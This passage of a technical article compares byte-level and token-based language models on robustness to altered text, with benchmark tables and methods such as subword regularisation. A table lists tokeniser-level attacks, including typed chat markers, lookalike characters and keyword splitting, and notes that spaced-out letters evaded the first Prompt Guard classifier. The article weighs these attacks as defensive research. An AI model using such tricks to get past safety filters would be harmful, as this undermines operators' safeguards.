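| All fourteen | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

ByT5 did best on English spelling and grammar mistakes, but its overall advantage was small.

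TokenMonster did better overall with an English-only vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this is because it represents a word more consistently. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, for example, while TokenMonster uses one. But the model using TokenMonster was less accurate on the unaltered questions.

Merging strings helps with Unicode styling. XGLM's tokeniser uses NFKC, which turns many styled letters into plain ones, so XGLM lost only 0.11 of its accuracy. ByT5 received an unfamiliar sequence of bytes and lost 0.53. The drawback of merging is that XGLM can't reproduce the styled letters.

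### Newer byte-level models

Plain byte-level models are slow because byte sequences are long. Newer designs group bytes into patches and do most of their computation on the patches. *Byte Latent Transformer* starts a new patch where the next byte is hard for a small model to predict, while H-Net learns where to put the boundaries.

The papers on these two models, *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) and *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), altered the questions in HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best of four endings to a passage. They randomly changed the case of letters, deleted or repeated letters, capitalised all the text, or capitalised it and put spaces between all the letters.

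| Model | Original text | Average over alterations | Spaced-out capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte Latent Transformer | 80.6% | 64.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3 trained on the same data | 79.1% | 56.9% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 with 16 times as much data | 80.7% | 64.3% | 61.3% |
| H-Net, two stages | 62.2% | 40.9% | 31.1% |
| Token-based model matched to H-Net | 58.0% | 32.3% | 31.6% |

With equal training data, the byte-level models were 7 to 9 percentage points more accurate on altered text than token-based ones. But Llama 3.1 matched the Byte Latent Transformer's average by training on far more data, and it did better on spaced-out capitals. H-Net was no better than its token-based counterpart on spaced-out capitals, and neither scored far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Robust Intelligence also evaded the first Prompt Guard by spacing out letters, so using bytes wouldn't necessarily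 have stopped that attack.

Robustness scores can also make a weak model look better than it is. In a smaller comparison in *Dynamic Chunking*, a plain byte-level model got a robustness score of 36.9, compared with 20.2 for a token-based one, although their accuracy on altered text was almost the same, at 30.7 and 30.9 per cent. The byte-level model's accuracy fell less because it was only 40.5 per cent on the original text, compared with 54.5 per cent for the token-based model.

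Grouping bytes saves time but makes a model worse at editing individual characters. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, trained small models to insert, delete and swap characters. A plain byte-level model averaged 76.6 per cent and a token-based one 39.7 per cent, but the token-based model generated text 3.6 times as fast. Models that grouped bytes scored between 54.9 and 71.5 per cent. The best compromise alternated between layers that process every byte and layers that process groups. One such model scored 68.1 per cent and trained twice as fast as the plain byte-level model, using less than half the memory.

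Whether byte-level models are now practical depends on how developers make them. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes them as consistently behind token-based models in training efficiency and performance. *Bolmo* (2025) avoids much of the training by converting existing models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and reports similar or better quality at nearly the same speed. However, Bolmo groups bytes, and Edman and Fraser note that it scored only about 6 points higher on a test of character skills than the model it was converted from.

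### Which attacks bytes prevent

The table considers a model that processes every byte separately, with no clean-up beforehand.

| Attack | Effect of using bytes |
|---|---|
| Turning different words into the unknown token | Impossible, because every character has its own bytes |
| Choosing another segmentation of the same string | Impossible, because each string has only one byte sequence |
| Giving "deny" the identifier of "allow" | Impossible, because words have no identifiers |
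| Adding a letter to break up a keyword | Still possible, but more of the keyword survives |
| Typing chat markers | Still possible if the software turns markers in messages into control tokens |
| Using lookalike or invisible characters | Still possible, because they add or change bytes |
| Using ciphers, synonyms or persuasion | Still possible |

These protections don't cover strings that the operator's software merges beforehand, for instance by deleting spaces. The second row also assumes that the software rejects byte sequences that don't form valid text, because someone who can submit identifiers directly might send such a sequence.

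Models that group bytes are harder to judge because the boundaries depend on the text, so an attacker might find small changes that split a keyword between patches. The model would still receive all the bytes, but it might use them less well. The robustness tests used fixed types of alteration, so they don't show how byte-level models would perform if an attacker searched for the most damaging change.

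The Byte Latent Transformer looks up vectors for short groups of bytes in a table with a limited number of rows, so different groups can share a row. Different strings still become different inputs, because the model also receives each byte separately.

### Training on varied segmentations

Developers who keep a token vocabulary can instead train the model on several segmentations of the same text. Kudo introduced this idea for machine translation in 2018 as subword regularisation, and BPE-dropout followed in 2020. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) cites later work in which a version of the method improved results on a multilingual benchmark by up to 2.5 points. The method in *StochasTok* (2025) runs after the normal tokeniser, so it works with any tokeniser.

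This training avoids the conflict between sensitivity and invariance. All segmentations of a string decode to that same string, so a model can ignore how a string is segmented without confusing "unite" with "untie".

Besides attacking their fine-tuned Llama model, Steger and colleagues tested it on random segmentations of the same questions about letters. The table shows how its accuracy changed.

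| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, canonical | Change with random segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok, few splits | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok, many splits | 95.0% | −0.3 points |
| Uniform sampling, many splits | 94.8% | +2.8 points |

However, random tests don't show how a model performs against an attacker. Uniform sampling removed all of the loss caused by random segmentation, but only part of the loss caused by a deliberate search.

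The extra computation happens during training. The researchers used 10,000 examples and segmented each in ten ways. At the highest setting, they made as many splits as there were original tokens, so the sequences were about twice as long. Pretraining a small model on varied segmentations gave it only mild protection, and it became much more robust only when fine-tuning used them too.

A simpler option is to leave the model unchanged and put ten solved examples with varied segmentations in the prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised accuracy on randomly segmented letter questions from 70.3 per cent to about 81 per cent. On six other tests, the gains were at most 5 points. The most varied examples lowered accuracy on canonically segmented questions in a common-sense test from 68.3 to 62.3 per cent. If an operator controls the input, re-encoding it removes unusual segmentations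 without these drawbacks.

Training on varied segmentations doesn't teach a model to handle changed letters, so developers need to train it on altered text. When Tao and colleagues randomly altered characters in half of BERT's training pairs, the model kept 59 per cent of its score under 10 per cent character noise, up from 52 per cent, but did slightly worse on clean text. CANINE kept 70 per cent. Training on random noise also prepares a model poorly for changes chosen by an attacker. In tests by Jones and colleagues, a BERT model trained on random typos still got only 12.2 per cent of answers right against typos chosen by a search.
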